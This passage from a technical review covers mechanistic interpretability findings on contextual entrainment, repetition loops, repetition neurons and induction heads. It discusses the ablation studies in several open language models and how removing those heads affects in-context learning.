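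The main results also hold in Mistral-7B (2023) and Qwen2.5-7B (2024). In both models, searches on single relations found 79 of the 80 shared heads, and heads selected for one relation worked best on that relation but also helped with others. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the prompts used fixed sentence patterns with one-token answers, so it is uncertain whether the same heads matter in long documents.

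Another problem is that the prompts repeat sentence patterns, so the shared heads may include general induction heads. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", an induction head would promote "Tokyo" because it follows the first "is" and the prompt ends with another "is". These prompts therefore cannot separate the effect of these heads from the kind of entrainment that a lone random word produces.

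### Repeating whole sentences

The studies described so far score a single next token, but a model usually answers in sentences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families on whole sentences. The prompt might contain "Paris is part of France" and then ask which country Tokyo is in. They measured how likely the model was to respond with the sentence about Paris:

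entrainment = (average log-probability of the sentence's tokens, with the context) − (the same average, without the context)

For six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average was 2.02. If the logarithms are natural, this makes each token of the sentence about 7.5 times as likely.

This measure also partly reflects induction. To score "France", the researchers give the model the first part of the response, "Paris is part of", which repeats the context word for word. An induction head could then easily supply "France". A high score shows that a model readily finishes a sentence it has seen before, but not that it would start repeating the sentence on its own.

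Liu and Chu therefore also let the models answer freely. The table shows the percentage of factual questions the models answered correctly with no context and after an unrelated true statement.

| Model | Base version: no context | Base version: with statement | Instruction-tuned version: no context | Instruction-tuned version: with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (2024) | 57.0 | 7.6 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
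| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 79.4 | 44.7 | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 67.4 | 54.4 | 80.8 | 81.4 |

A true but unhelpful sentence can greatly reduce a base model's accuracy, and instruction tuning makes the drop much smaller. But these figures do not show that the wrong answers were copied from the context. When the context was the model's own earlier answer, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma model fell from 80.8 to 53.2 percent. Most of those earlier answers were right, so copying them would have kept accuracy high, and something other than copying must have caused many of the errors in that test.

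The effect also extends to opinions. Liu and Chu used 130 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. For example, a model read a statement about having immigrants as neighbors and then had to say how important family is. It became more likely to repeat the statement about neighbors, and sometimes it changed its position. In the six models, answers that had supported a view still did so 82 percent of the time after a supportive statement on another topic, but only 73 percent of the time after an opposing one.

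To find the heads involved, Liu and Chu used a similar mask search with two changes. The reward for widening the gap levels off once the model prefers its own answer over the repeated sentence, and a penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions when there is no context. Both changes should limit the kind of overshoot found for capitals. Liu and Chu ran the search on 16 relations. The shared set consists of the heads that the search switched off for at least half of these relations, which were 2 to 4 percent of each model's heads. The results below are averages over the six models.

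| Heads set to zero | Sentence entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Relation-specific heads | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |

The shared heads account for only about half of the effect here, whereas removing Zheng and Shi's 80 shared heads worked as well as removing relation-specific ones. The size of the sets may explain much of this difference, since removing only 40 shared heads (about 4 percent of the model's heads) in their study also regained only part of the lost margin.

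The accuracy results are less encouraging than the entrainment scores. The context lowers the models' accuracy by 16.8 points on average, and removing the shared heads recovers 3.8 of those points. Removing the relation-specific heads almost eliminates sentence entrainment but recovers only 1.4 points, partly because it also damages the model's ability to answer at all. Either most of the accuracy loss has some other cause, or the ablations do enough harm to hide their benefit.

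### Larger models

Liu and Chu found that sentence entrainment weakens modestly as models get larger. They compared 20 models from the Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, which date from 2023 to 2025 and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On the opinion questions, the score fell from 3.91 in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. For false statements about the queried fact itself, the score rose slightly with model size.

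By contrast, Niu and colleagues saw no difference between smaller and larger models, but the models they tested had only 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and Llama-2 was the only family they tested in two sizes. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the effect of related contexts on Llama-2 weakened, while the effects of irrelevant contexts and random words grew (see the first table in this section).

Two models are too few to establish a trend, but Kukreja and colleagues found the same split when they measured single-token entrainment in seven older Cerebras-GPT models, released in 2023 with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. In related contexts, the distractor's logit increased by 7.06 in the smallest model and 3.90 in the largest. The increase was instead larger in the largest model for irrelevant contexts (4.61, up from 3.02) and random words (1.97, up from 0.82). Across six Pythia models,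 the increases changed with size in the same directions.

They describe these trends with a power law, E = a × N^b, where E is the increase in the logit, N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. For Cerebras-GPT, b is −0.135 for related contexts and +0.217 for random words. A model ten times as large would show about 27 percent less entrainment from a related sentence and 65 percent more from a random word.

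The decline that Liu and Chu report for factual questions fits this pattern, because their true statements always come from the same relation as the question. The decline for opinions fits less well, because the statements used there concern other topics. But their measure depends heavily on how readily a model finishes a familiar sentence, so its trend may differ from the one for single words.

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The distractor's logit does increase more in larger models, but the correct answer also does better against the distractor. With a random word in the prompt, the correct answer leads by 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and by 8.24 in the largest. With an irrelevant sentence, its lead grows from 3.33 to 5.96. With a related sentence, the distractor leads by 4.09 in the smallest model, while the correct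 answer leads by 4.37 in the largest. Larger models recall the answers better, and in these tests this more than offsets their stronger echoing of random words.

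## Getting stuck in repetition loops

A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output. Each time it copies a phrase, it therefore has one more example of that phrase to copy. Sometimes a model keeps repeating a word or a few sentences until it reaches its length limit.

A model stuck in a loop mostly copies its own output, whereas in the cases so far it copied text from whoever wrote the prompt. Loops are a particular problem with greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable token. People often choose it when they need the same prompt to give the same output every time.

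### How repetition feeds on itself

An induction head finds one match for the current token if the sentence has occurred once before, and two if it has occurred twice. Both matches point to the same next token. Each new match leaves less of the head's attention for everything else.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an induction head divides its attention between the matching positions and the first token of the text, where such heads attend when there is no match. Each match gets as much attention as the first token. The head raises the repeated word's logit by 6 times the share of attention on the matches, while the rest of the model gives a new word a logit 3.5 higher than the repeated word's. For simplicity, the model can choose only between these two words.

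| Earlier copies of the sentence | Attention on the matches | Push toward the repeated word | Lead of the repeated word | Probability of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.5 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 5.0 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 5.5 | +2.0 | 88% |

With greedy decoding, one copy is not enough to start a loop, because the new word is still more probable. If the sentence occurs twice for any reason, the repeated word becomes more probable, and the model then outputs it every time. A model that samples, drawing each token at random according to its probability, can still escape, but its chance of choosing the new word falls from 62 percent after one copy to 12 percent after ten. The head works the same way throughout, and the chance falls because the text contains more copies.

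Real models have many copying heads, and some match several preceding tokens at once, so a long repeated passage should give them a better match than a single repeated word. Other heads, such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small, suppress copying, so the overall effect has to be measured. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, credit Xu and colleagues (2022) with first demonstrating the effect. Xu and colleagues found that models, unlike human writers, increasingly favor sentences they have already written, and called this the self-reinforcement effect.

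### Induction heads and requested repetition

Wang and colleagues attribute loops to induction heads that gain too much control over the model's output, a condition they call toxicity. To provoke loops, they asked models to repeat a given token a specified number of times, from 2 to 512. For counts above 8, they supplied the first 8 tokens of the answer. They tested instruction-tuned models from 2024: Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Gemma-2 (9 billion).

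All the models tended to continue past the requested number, and the excess grew sharply as that number increased. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply count badly, because they overshot much more often than they stopped early. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that has lost count has no cue to stop at any particular point and would also overshoot if it continued the pattern.

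The models easily got stuck repeating common words and numbers but often stopped repeating rare tokens too early. A basic induction circuit works the same way for any token, so something else probably affects when a model stops.

To find the induction heads, Wang and colleagues used a sequence of random tokens in which one token, the prefix, appears twice. A model that copies will predict that the token after the first prefix also follows the second. They then replaced that token with a random one, ran the model again, and restored the output of one head at a time to its value from the original run:

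importance of a head = (logit with the head restored − logit in the altered run) / (logit in the original run − logit in the altered run)

In an invented example, the token that the model should copy has a logit of 10 in the original run, 2 in the altered run and 4 with one head restored. Restoring the head recovers 2 of the 8 points lost, so its importance is 0.25. Wang and colleagues count the top 2 percent of heads by this measure as induction heads. Most of them are in the middle and later layers.

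The toxicity ratio is the share of total importance that belongs to these heads at a given point in the output:

toxicity ratio = (sum of |importance| over the induction heads) / (sum of |importance| over all heads)

A ratio of 0.65 or more counts as toxic. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to repeat a token 512 times, the ratio rose sharply over 512 tokens of output. It stayed fairly low on MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, two sets of test questions. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different tokens, started at similar values in the toxic and normal conditions (4.8 and 5.2) but fell faster in the toxic condition, at a reported rate of 1.7 compared with 0.3.

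We would expect the ratio to rise whenever repetition is the right continuation, as it is here for the first 512 tokens. The rise shows that the induction heads supply most of the measured influence. Wang and colleagues go further and say that these heads suppress the others, but the other heads may just have little to contribute. Their mathematical argument for the fall in entropy is also weak, because it assumes that the model starts by assigning equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is far from how models behave in ordinary text.

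Weakening the heads is a better test of whether they cause the loops. Wang and colleagues divided each induction head's output by log(t + 2), where t is the token's position in the generated text, so that the heads lose influence as the text gets longer. They compared this with dividing by t and with halving the heads' output at every position. The table shows how much of their strength the heads keep, assuming natural logarithms, and how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeated the token when asked for 512 repetitions.

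| Change to the induction heads | Strength at token 10 | Strength at token 100 | Repetitions produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.50 | 0.50 | Past the length limit |
| Divided by log(t + 2) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 118.9 |
| Divided by t | 0.10 | 0.01 | 186.7 |

Wang and colleagues write that the logarithmic version makes the model follow requested counts accurately up to 512, but in their table the model stops after about 119 repetitions. The logarithmic version prevents the endless loop but makes the model stop too early. It raises perplexity on ordinary writing tasks only from 2.21 to 2.25.

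The last row of the table also fits the theory poorly. With division by t, the heads have almost no influence after 100 tokens, yet the model kept repeating for longer than with the milder logarithmic version. Copying heads outside the top 2 percent, or some other part of the model, may have kept the repetition going. So the experiment supports the idea that induction heads play a role in repetition that a prompt asks for, but not the claim that their dominance explains loops in general.

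### Loops that nobody asked for

Users rarely ask a model to repeat a token 512 times. Most troublesome loops start in the middle of ordinary writing, and there is evidence that they work differently from requested repetition, even though the output looks the same.

When the examples in a prompt require copying, the repetition depends on a specific network of attention heads that gradually specialize during training. Repetition that follows natural text appears early in training and has no clearly defined circuit. In this second kind of repetition, attention falls disproportionately on tokens that carry little information, possibly because the model has found nothing relevant in the context and repeats itself as a fallback.

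If this is right, a loop can result from too little useful information as well as from overly strong copying heads. Weakening those heads might then remove the repetition without giving the model anything better to write. Dahiya and Blondin found that copying develops before suppression in small Pythia models, which could also help explain why such loops appear early. But their evidence comes from a task where the model chooses between two names, which is very different from a loop in running text.

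Removing induction heads from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium can increase repetition of nearby text, so these heads do not always promote repetition. An induction head retrieves what came next in an earlier passage, which can help the model continue the text as well as lead it to repeat what it has just written. Without that information, a model may have fewer alternatives to repeating the last few words.

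### Repetition neurons

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that respond to loops arising in ordinary text generation. They studied four models: Gemma-2B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese LLM-jp-3-1.8B, all from 2024, and Pythia-2.8B from 2023. They let each model continue from ten randomly generated tokens and collected 1,000 texts in which it began to repeat itself.

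A text counted as repetitive if the same sequence of ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. The loop begins, by their definition, where the sequence appears for the second time. For every neuron in the feed-forward blocks, they then calculated this score:

score = (average activity over the 30 tokens from the start of the loop) − (average activity over the 30 tokens before it)

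Only a few neurons had very high scores. In Gemma-2B, the four highest-scoring neurons became more active as the repetition went on, as one would expect if they respond to repeated text. In all four models, the last layer had the most high-scoring neurons, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer make the model continue it.

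The score measures only how a neuron's activity correlates with repetition. To test whether the neurons cause it, Hiraoka and Inui generated another 100 repetitive texts per model and set the neurons to zero from the point where each loop began. This reduced the number of texts with loops by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had a smaller effect. The models' perplexity changed little. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the problem and leave the rest unexplained.

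In the reverse experiment, researchers took 100 texts without loops and added 1.0 to the activity of each repetition neuron from the 51st token on. Loops became common, more so than after the same change to random neurons. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains. It finished its sentence normally, then kept repeating sentences it had written before the change. The neurons seem to have pushed the model to copy earlier text, since it did not get stuck on the word it was writing when the change began.

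However, changing random neurons also produced many loops. This fits the idea that models repeat themselves when something disturbs their normal processing, and it means the effect is less specific to the repetition neurons than it first appears.

If induction heads activate the repetition neurons, the heads should be slightly earlier in the network than the neurons. Hiraoka and Inui looked for induction heads, meaning heads that put more than half their attention on the tokens that should come next in the repeated passage. They also looked for heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, which they call self-finding heads. In the text "a b c d e c d e c d e", an induction head attends from the last "e" to an earlier "c", and a self-finding head attends to an earlier "e".

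In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons and induction heads are concentrated in two of the same regions, but the largest group of induction heads is in layer 14, while the largest group of repetition neurons is in layer 18, the last layer. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the positions of the neurons and induction heads don't align strongly, although some repetition neurons in earlier layers are near self-finding heads. Position is weak evidence of a connection, because a head can affect a neuron many layers later through the residual stream, and components in the same layer may be unrelated.

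Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) study the same failure in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. They examine features, which are patterns of activity inside the model, instead of the individual heads or neurons that the other researchers study.

### Reducing loops without losing the ability to learn from examples

Removing a repetition neuron is worthwhile only if it doesn't damage anything more important. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons.

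In each of the five tasks, the model had to recognize a pattern from labeled examples. In one, "XHXH" followed the pattern and "ZEWF" did not. In another, the pattern was a fruit followed by an animal, as in "grape shark". The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn how to use them from the five or ten examples in each prompt.

Doan and colleagues set 250 repetition neurons to zero in the first, middle or last part of the network. In a separate test, they switched off the 3 percent of attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 31 heads). The table shows, in percentage points, how each intervention changed the share of pattern items the model labeled correctly when the prompt had ten demonstrations.

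| Task | Early neurons off | Middle neurons off | Late neurons off | Induction heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (XHXH) | −0.7 | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| Recursion (VDDD) | −0.6 | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| Symmetry (XBVBX) | +0.5 | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| Fruit, then animal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −1.7 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

The late neurons and the induction heads are clearly important for these tasks, while the middle neurons matter much less. Turning off the induction heads raised accuracy on items without the pattern, by 14.5 points on the XHXH task, so part of the damage is a shift in which label the model prefers. Half of the items have the pattern, so overall accuracy on that task fell by about 31 points, compared with the 76.7-point drop in the table for items with the pattern. That is still a large loss, and Doan and colleagues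 found that some of the model's answers were no longer usable.

Switching off both the induction heads and the late repetition neurons reduced accuracy on pattern items by more than 90 percent in three of the five tasks. The researchers interpret this to mean that the heads detect the repetition and then activate the neurons that continue it. But if the neurons only passed on what the heads detected, switching off the heads alone would have reduced accuracy just as much. The additional loss from switching off the neurons suggests that they also get information from elsewhere, or that other heads can partly replace the missing ones.

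Doan and colleagues had the model regenerate 100 texts that had originally become repetitive, and made the same changes where each loop began. Switching off the top 3 percent of induction heads sharply reduced the number of loops. This is better evidence that induction heads contribute to spontaneous loops than the experiments with requested repetition. However, removing random heads also reduced loops somewhat, and removing more induction heads brought some of the repetition back. A severely damaged model may repeat itself for reasons unrelated to induction heads.

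Switching off the late neurons cut repetition by up to 40 percent but greatly reduced accuracy on the pattern tasks. Switching off the middle neurons also reduced repetition, with little loss of accuracy, so Doan and colleagues recommend targeting those. These neurons make up about one in 1,800, a far smaller share than the 3 to 8 percent of a layer that Ali and colleagues pruned to stop models from repeating the answers in demonstrations.

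The recommendation holds up on two ordinary tasks, at least for accuracy. On film reviews with five demonstrations, the model scored 0.889 out of 1. It scored 0.896 without the middle neurons and 0.857 without the late ones. In translation from Czech, German and Chinese into English, removing the middle neurons changed BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, by less than one point. Removing the late neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points.

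But the translations do not show the intended benefit. Doan and colleagues report less repetition after switching off the middle neurons, yet the ratio of distinct word pairs to all word pairs in the translations fell slightly, by 0.003 to 0.005. Less repetition should have raised it. Perhaps the translations had hardly any loops to begin with, in which case we can learn something from the test about the method's side effects but little about how well it reduces repetition.

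Doan and colleagues report broadly similar results for Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and Llama-2-13B (2023) when they removed heads and neurons together. None of the models in these experiments was trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A loop in such reasoning could leave no room for the answer, but the experiments do not test whether copying heads would cause it.

### Repetition in the training data

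These experiments locate loops in the trained network but do not explain why training produces a network that loops. Researchers have also looked for the cause in the training text. Vera Zúñiga (2026) reviews both accounts in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*.

Fu and colleagues (2021) blamed words that are likely to follow many different words. They call this property high inflow and calculate it by adding up probabilities:

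inflow of a word = sum, over all possible preceding words, of P(word | preceding word)

Suppose "the" follows "in" with a probability of 0.6, "of" with 0.5 and "saw" with 0.3 (invented values). Adding these probabilities gives "the" an inflow of 1.4 from these three words alone. Many word sequences lead to a word with high inflow, so a model that always picks a probable continuation will keep returning to it. On this view, loops come from the structure of language itself and don't require a copying head.

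Li and colleagues (2023) tested the influence of training text more directly. They divided five datasets by how repetitive the text was and trained GPT-2 models on the different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitively. To test whether the repetitive text caused this, they randomly blocked the models' attention to repeated words during training, and the models became less repetitive. A related method leaves copyable tokens out of the training loss.

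Li and colleagues also re-examined the role of inflow. One remedy for high inflow is to merge certain pairs of words into single units. They found that merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive worked as well as merging all the high-inflow pairs, while merging an equally small random selection did not. So the remedy seems to work by reducing repetition in the data. They argue that this repetition also explains the self-reinforcement effect, though they acknowledge that a model's architecture and size, whose effects they did not measure, may also contribute.

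This account is more compatible with the one about induction heads than it may seem. A network learns to copy because copying helps it predict its training text, which it does only if the text repeats itself. According to Vera Zúñiga's summary of Aoyama and Wilcox's *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), how often pairs of neighboring tokens recur determines whether induction heads form at all. Repetitive data could therefore cause loops by teaching the model to copy.

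Repetition in training data can also weaken copying. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that training a model on the same data repeatedly does disproportionate damage to its induction heads. The damage is concentrated in a certain range of repetition rather than growing steadily with the amount. If strong induction heads were the only cause of loops, this kind of repetition should make loops less common.

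The apparent conflict may come from two meanings of "repetition". Repeating a phrase within a document encourages a model to look back at earlier text, whereas repeating a whole document many times in the training data encourages the model to memorize it, so that it no longer needs to look back. A good test of the induction-head account would be whether a model with damaged induction heads loops less often or in a different way.

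### Comparing models trained on the same text

A theoretical paper, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026), treats repetition as a property of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, regardless of how tokens are selected. In an idealized transformer with an extremely long context, the prediction eventually depends only on the current token. With greedy decoding, such a model must loop, because its finite vocabulary forces it to reuse a token at some point, and it then continues exactly as it did the first time.

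Vera Zúñiga examined real models under a similar restriction. Each of 17 models received only two tokens, chose the most probable next one, dropped the older of the two and repeated the process. He started each model from 96 random pairs and counted how many paths ended in a token that the model then repeated forever. He calls a model a funnel if at least 30 percent of the paths end this way and at least 30 percent reach the same final token. Eight models, from seven families, are funnels. Every model stayed in the same class when he used a second set of random starting pairs.

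The procedure is quite different from ordinary text generation. When the model is given the last 16 tokens instead of two, the share of paths that end in a repeated token drops to zero in four of six models. Putting nine tokens of text in front can also change a model's class. A model that is not a funnel can still loop, because a path through a finite set of token pairs must eventually return to an earlier pair, even if it never gets stuck on one token. Vera Zúñiga has not established how his measure relates to loops in generated text.

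The table compares seven models of two approximate sizes, released between 2021 and 2023. All were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, so the comparison can separate the influence of the training data from that of the model.

| Model | Paths that end in a repeated token | Paths that reach the most common final token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 45.8% | 45.3% |
| RWKV-4 430M | 1.0% | 52.1% |
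| Mamba 370M | 1.0% | 82.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 5.2% | 46.4% |
| RWKV-4 169M | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Mamba 130M | 0.0% | 57.3% |

Only the Pythia models are funnels, so neither the training text nor the size of the model determines the outcome. Attention alone doesn't explain the difference either. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent networks and have no attention heads, but GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia and is not a funnel. The families also differ in how they split text into tokens, the order of their training data and other details of training, any of which could matter.

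The Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters are all funnels, while none of the GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion are. The two larger GPT-Neo models still end up at the same token as the Pythia models, the line break. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, 59 percent of the paths reach it, more than in most of the Pythia models. But Pythia follows one line break with another, while GPT-Neo almost always moves on to a different token. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the paths lead and that something in the network determines whether they stay there.

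He also compared two versions of Pythia-410M, one of which was trained on a copy of the Pile with most duplicate documents removed. Both are funnels, with 45.8 and 42.7 percent of paths ending in a repeated token. This is not strong evidence against the training-data account. The deduplicated copy was smaller, so the model went through it about one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition. If repeated data does damage only within a certain range of repetition, the original Pile may also lie outside that range.

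The measurements do bear on Fu and colleagues' idea about inflow. They show that the paths lead to common tokens, not specifically to tokens with high inflow. In 12 of the 13 models where Vera Zúñiga could make the comparison, the most common final token was among the top 10 percent for inflow, but frequent words tend to have high inflow simply because they are frequent. When he compared each final token with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, it stood out for its inflow in only one model, and it typically ranked below the middle of the group. This agrees with Li and colleagues' earlier conclusion, from training experiments, that inflow matters only where it coincides with repetition.

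## What removing copying heads does to in-context learning

Removing five heads from GPT-J made it follow wrong labels less and reduced its accuracy with correct ones only slightly. Removing entrainment heads from Llama-3.1-8B also had fairly mild side effects on most tasks. Both results are surprising if induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models, as Olsson and colleagues suggest. Removing copying heads to stop a model from repeating the wrong word should then also take away much of its ability to learn from the prompt.

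### The original claim

Researchers usually measure in-context learning by giving a model demonstrations and counting its correct answers. Olsson and colleagues used ordinary text instead and measured how much better a model predicts a token when it has more text to go on. Yin and Steinhardt later named this measure the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = (average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token)

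Suppose a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.20 at position 50 and 0.30 at position 500. The losses are 1.61 and 1.20, so the difference is about 0.4. A model that gained nothing from the extra 450 tokens would score zero.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. A one-layer model never developed induction heads, which normally need another head in an earlier layer, and its token-loss difference stayed small.

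Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so the researchers also changed the network to let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it. A single head can then find the token that followed an earlier A without help from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did learn to use the longer context, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

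Ablation provides the most direct evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference disappeared. Removing the heads from small models with feed-forward blocks also reduced the difference, but they consider this only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most of it, because attention and feed-forward blocks can jointly produce effects that ablation cannot divide between them.

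"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its large models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. For these models, the claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning rests mainly on timing and on the resemblance to smaller models. The paper acknowledges that induction heads may be only one of several mechanisms that combine layers and appear at the same moment. It also notes that the mechanism driving in-context learning just after the jump may differ from the one driving it at the end of training.

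Some individual heads in a 13-billion-parameter model do more than repeat text. In one test, each line paired a month or a color with an animal or a fruit, followed by a colon and a number for that combination of categories. "April fish" and "March snake" were both 0, and "blue pear" was 3. At the colon after a new pair, one head put about 65 percent of its attention on the numbers that followed pairs of the same kind. The same head also scored high on repeated random tokens, so it meets the usual definition of an induction head. This shows that an induction head can support a more abstract task, but the test doesn't measure how much the model depends on that head.

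### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing ablations on two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. They removed the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2.

Their first tasks were the letter and word patterns that Doan and colleagues later used to study repetition neurons, with meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". In the word tasks with two labels, the demonstrations never shared a word with the test item in the same role. For example, a prompt that asked about "mango shark" could not contain "mango monkey", so matching identical words was not enough to solve the task. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten demonstrations, or twenty for the tasks with four labels. Guessing would give 50 percent with two labels and 25 percent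 with four.

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
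| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing ten induction heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, greatly lowers Llama's accuracy on repeated letters. Removing 3 percent of heads at random from the same layers lowered accuracy on that task by 11.6 points, so some of the loss comes from disturbing those layers at all. But removing the same number of induction heads lowered it by 39.8 points. InternLM2 is less sensitive on most tasks, though it loses 36 points on one.

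A model that always answered "Bar" would score 50 percent, so accuracy near 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the model guesses at random. Doan and colleagues' results point to a shift toward "Bar".

Crosbie and Shutova then tested whether the damage comes specifically from losing the induction pattern. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed earlier tokens similar to it. At the final colon, for example, the heads could no longer attend to the labels, because each label follows a colon. In the letter tasks, the block covered labels, line breaks and colons. In the word tasks, it also covered the second word of earlier pairs of the same kind.

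Blocking this attention in 1 percent of the heads did about as much damage as removing them. At 3 percent, blocking was often somewhat milder than removal in Llama, where accuracy on word pairs with two labels fell to 82.2 percent instead of 69.4. In InternLM2 it was more harmful, and accuracy on repeated letters fell to 61.2 percent instead of 72.5. A blocked head still has to distribute its attention over the remaining tokens, so it may pass on misleading information, whereas a removed head contributes only its average output.

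The test shows that the heads need to read these tokens, but not what they do with the information. Function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in demonstrations, so blocking the labels would disable them too. Telling the two kinds of head apart would require selecting them separately.

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of demonstrations as accuracy with ten demonstrations minus accuracy with none. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing 1 percent of its heads reduced this benefit by 63.8 percent if they were induction heads and by 11.8 percent if they were chosen at random. On film reviews, removing induction heads reduced the benefit by 113 percent, so the model did worse with demonstrations than without them.

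These percentages can make a small change look dramatic. If demonstrations raise accuracy by only 4 points, a loss of 4.5 points counts as a reduction of 113 percent. The direction of the effect is still informative. In every task where demonstrations had helped Llama, except hate speech detection, the ablation harmed accuracy more with demonstrations than without them. Random ablations did not show this pattern.

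The researchers also replaced the usual labels with "Foo" and "Bar" in the language tasks. Llama did better than chance on three of these tasks, and removing the 1 percent of its heads that scored highest as induction heads lowered accuracy by around 20 percent in each. Removing 3 percent did not lower accuracy further, so the highest-scoring heads seem to be responsible.

In an earlier study, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested a larger model, OPT-66B, released in 2022. They ranked its 4,608 attention heads by how strongly each affected the model's predictions on 14 tasks, then removed heads in steps, starting with the least important. Average accuracy with five demonstrations hardly changed until about 70 percent of the heads were gone.

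A small number of heads in OPT-66B scored well on prefix matching and copying, and these overlapped to varying degrees with the heads that mattered for the tasks. Bansal and colleagues read this as support for the claim about induction heads. But they removed heads based on importance for a task, not induction scores, so the ablation does not measure what induction heads contribute. It does show that a model of this size can lose many heads with little effect if they are the ones least important for the task.

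### Sparing the function-vector heads

Induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated, so removing induction heads might reduce accuracy even if copying contributes nothing. Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate the effect of copying from that of function vectors in twelve models: seven Pythia models and Llama-2-7B, all from 2023, and four GPT-2 models from 2019.

The researchers used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 other tasks to measure accuracy, so they could not have picked heads that happened to matter only for the test tasks. Each test task had 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations. The researchers removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads, starting with those that ranked highest for induction or for carrying function vectors.

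In the first round, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. As more heads were removed, the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads became more similar.

The correlation between the scores suggests why. Removing the top 2 percent of induction heads leaves most of the top function-vector heads in place, but removing the top 10 percent also removes many of them.

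The second round added an exclusion step. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and the researchers want to remove 100 induction heads. They first set aside the 20 heads with the highest function-vector scores, then remove the 100 heads with the highest induction scores from the rest. For the opposite ablation, they set aside the top 20 induction heads before removing function-vector heads.

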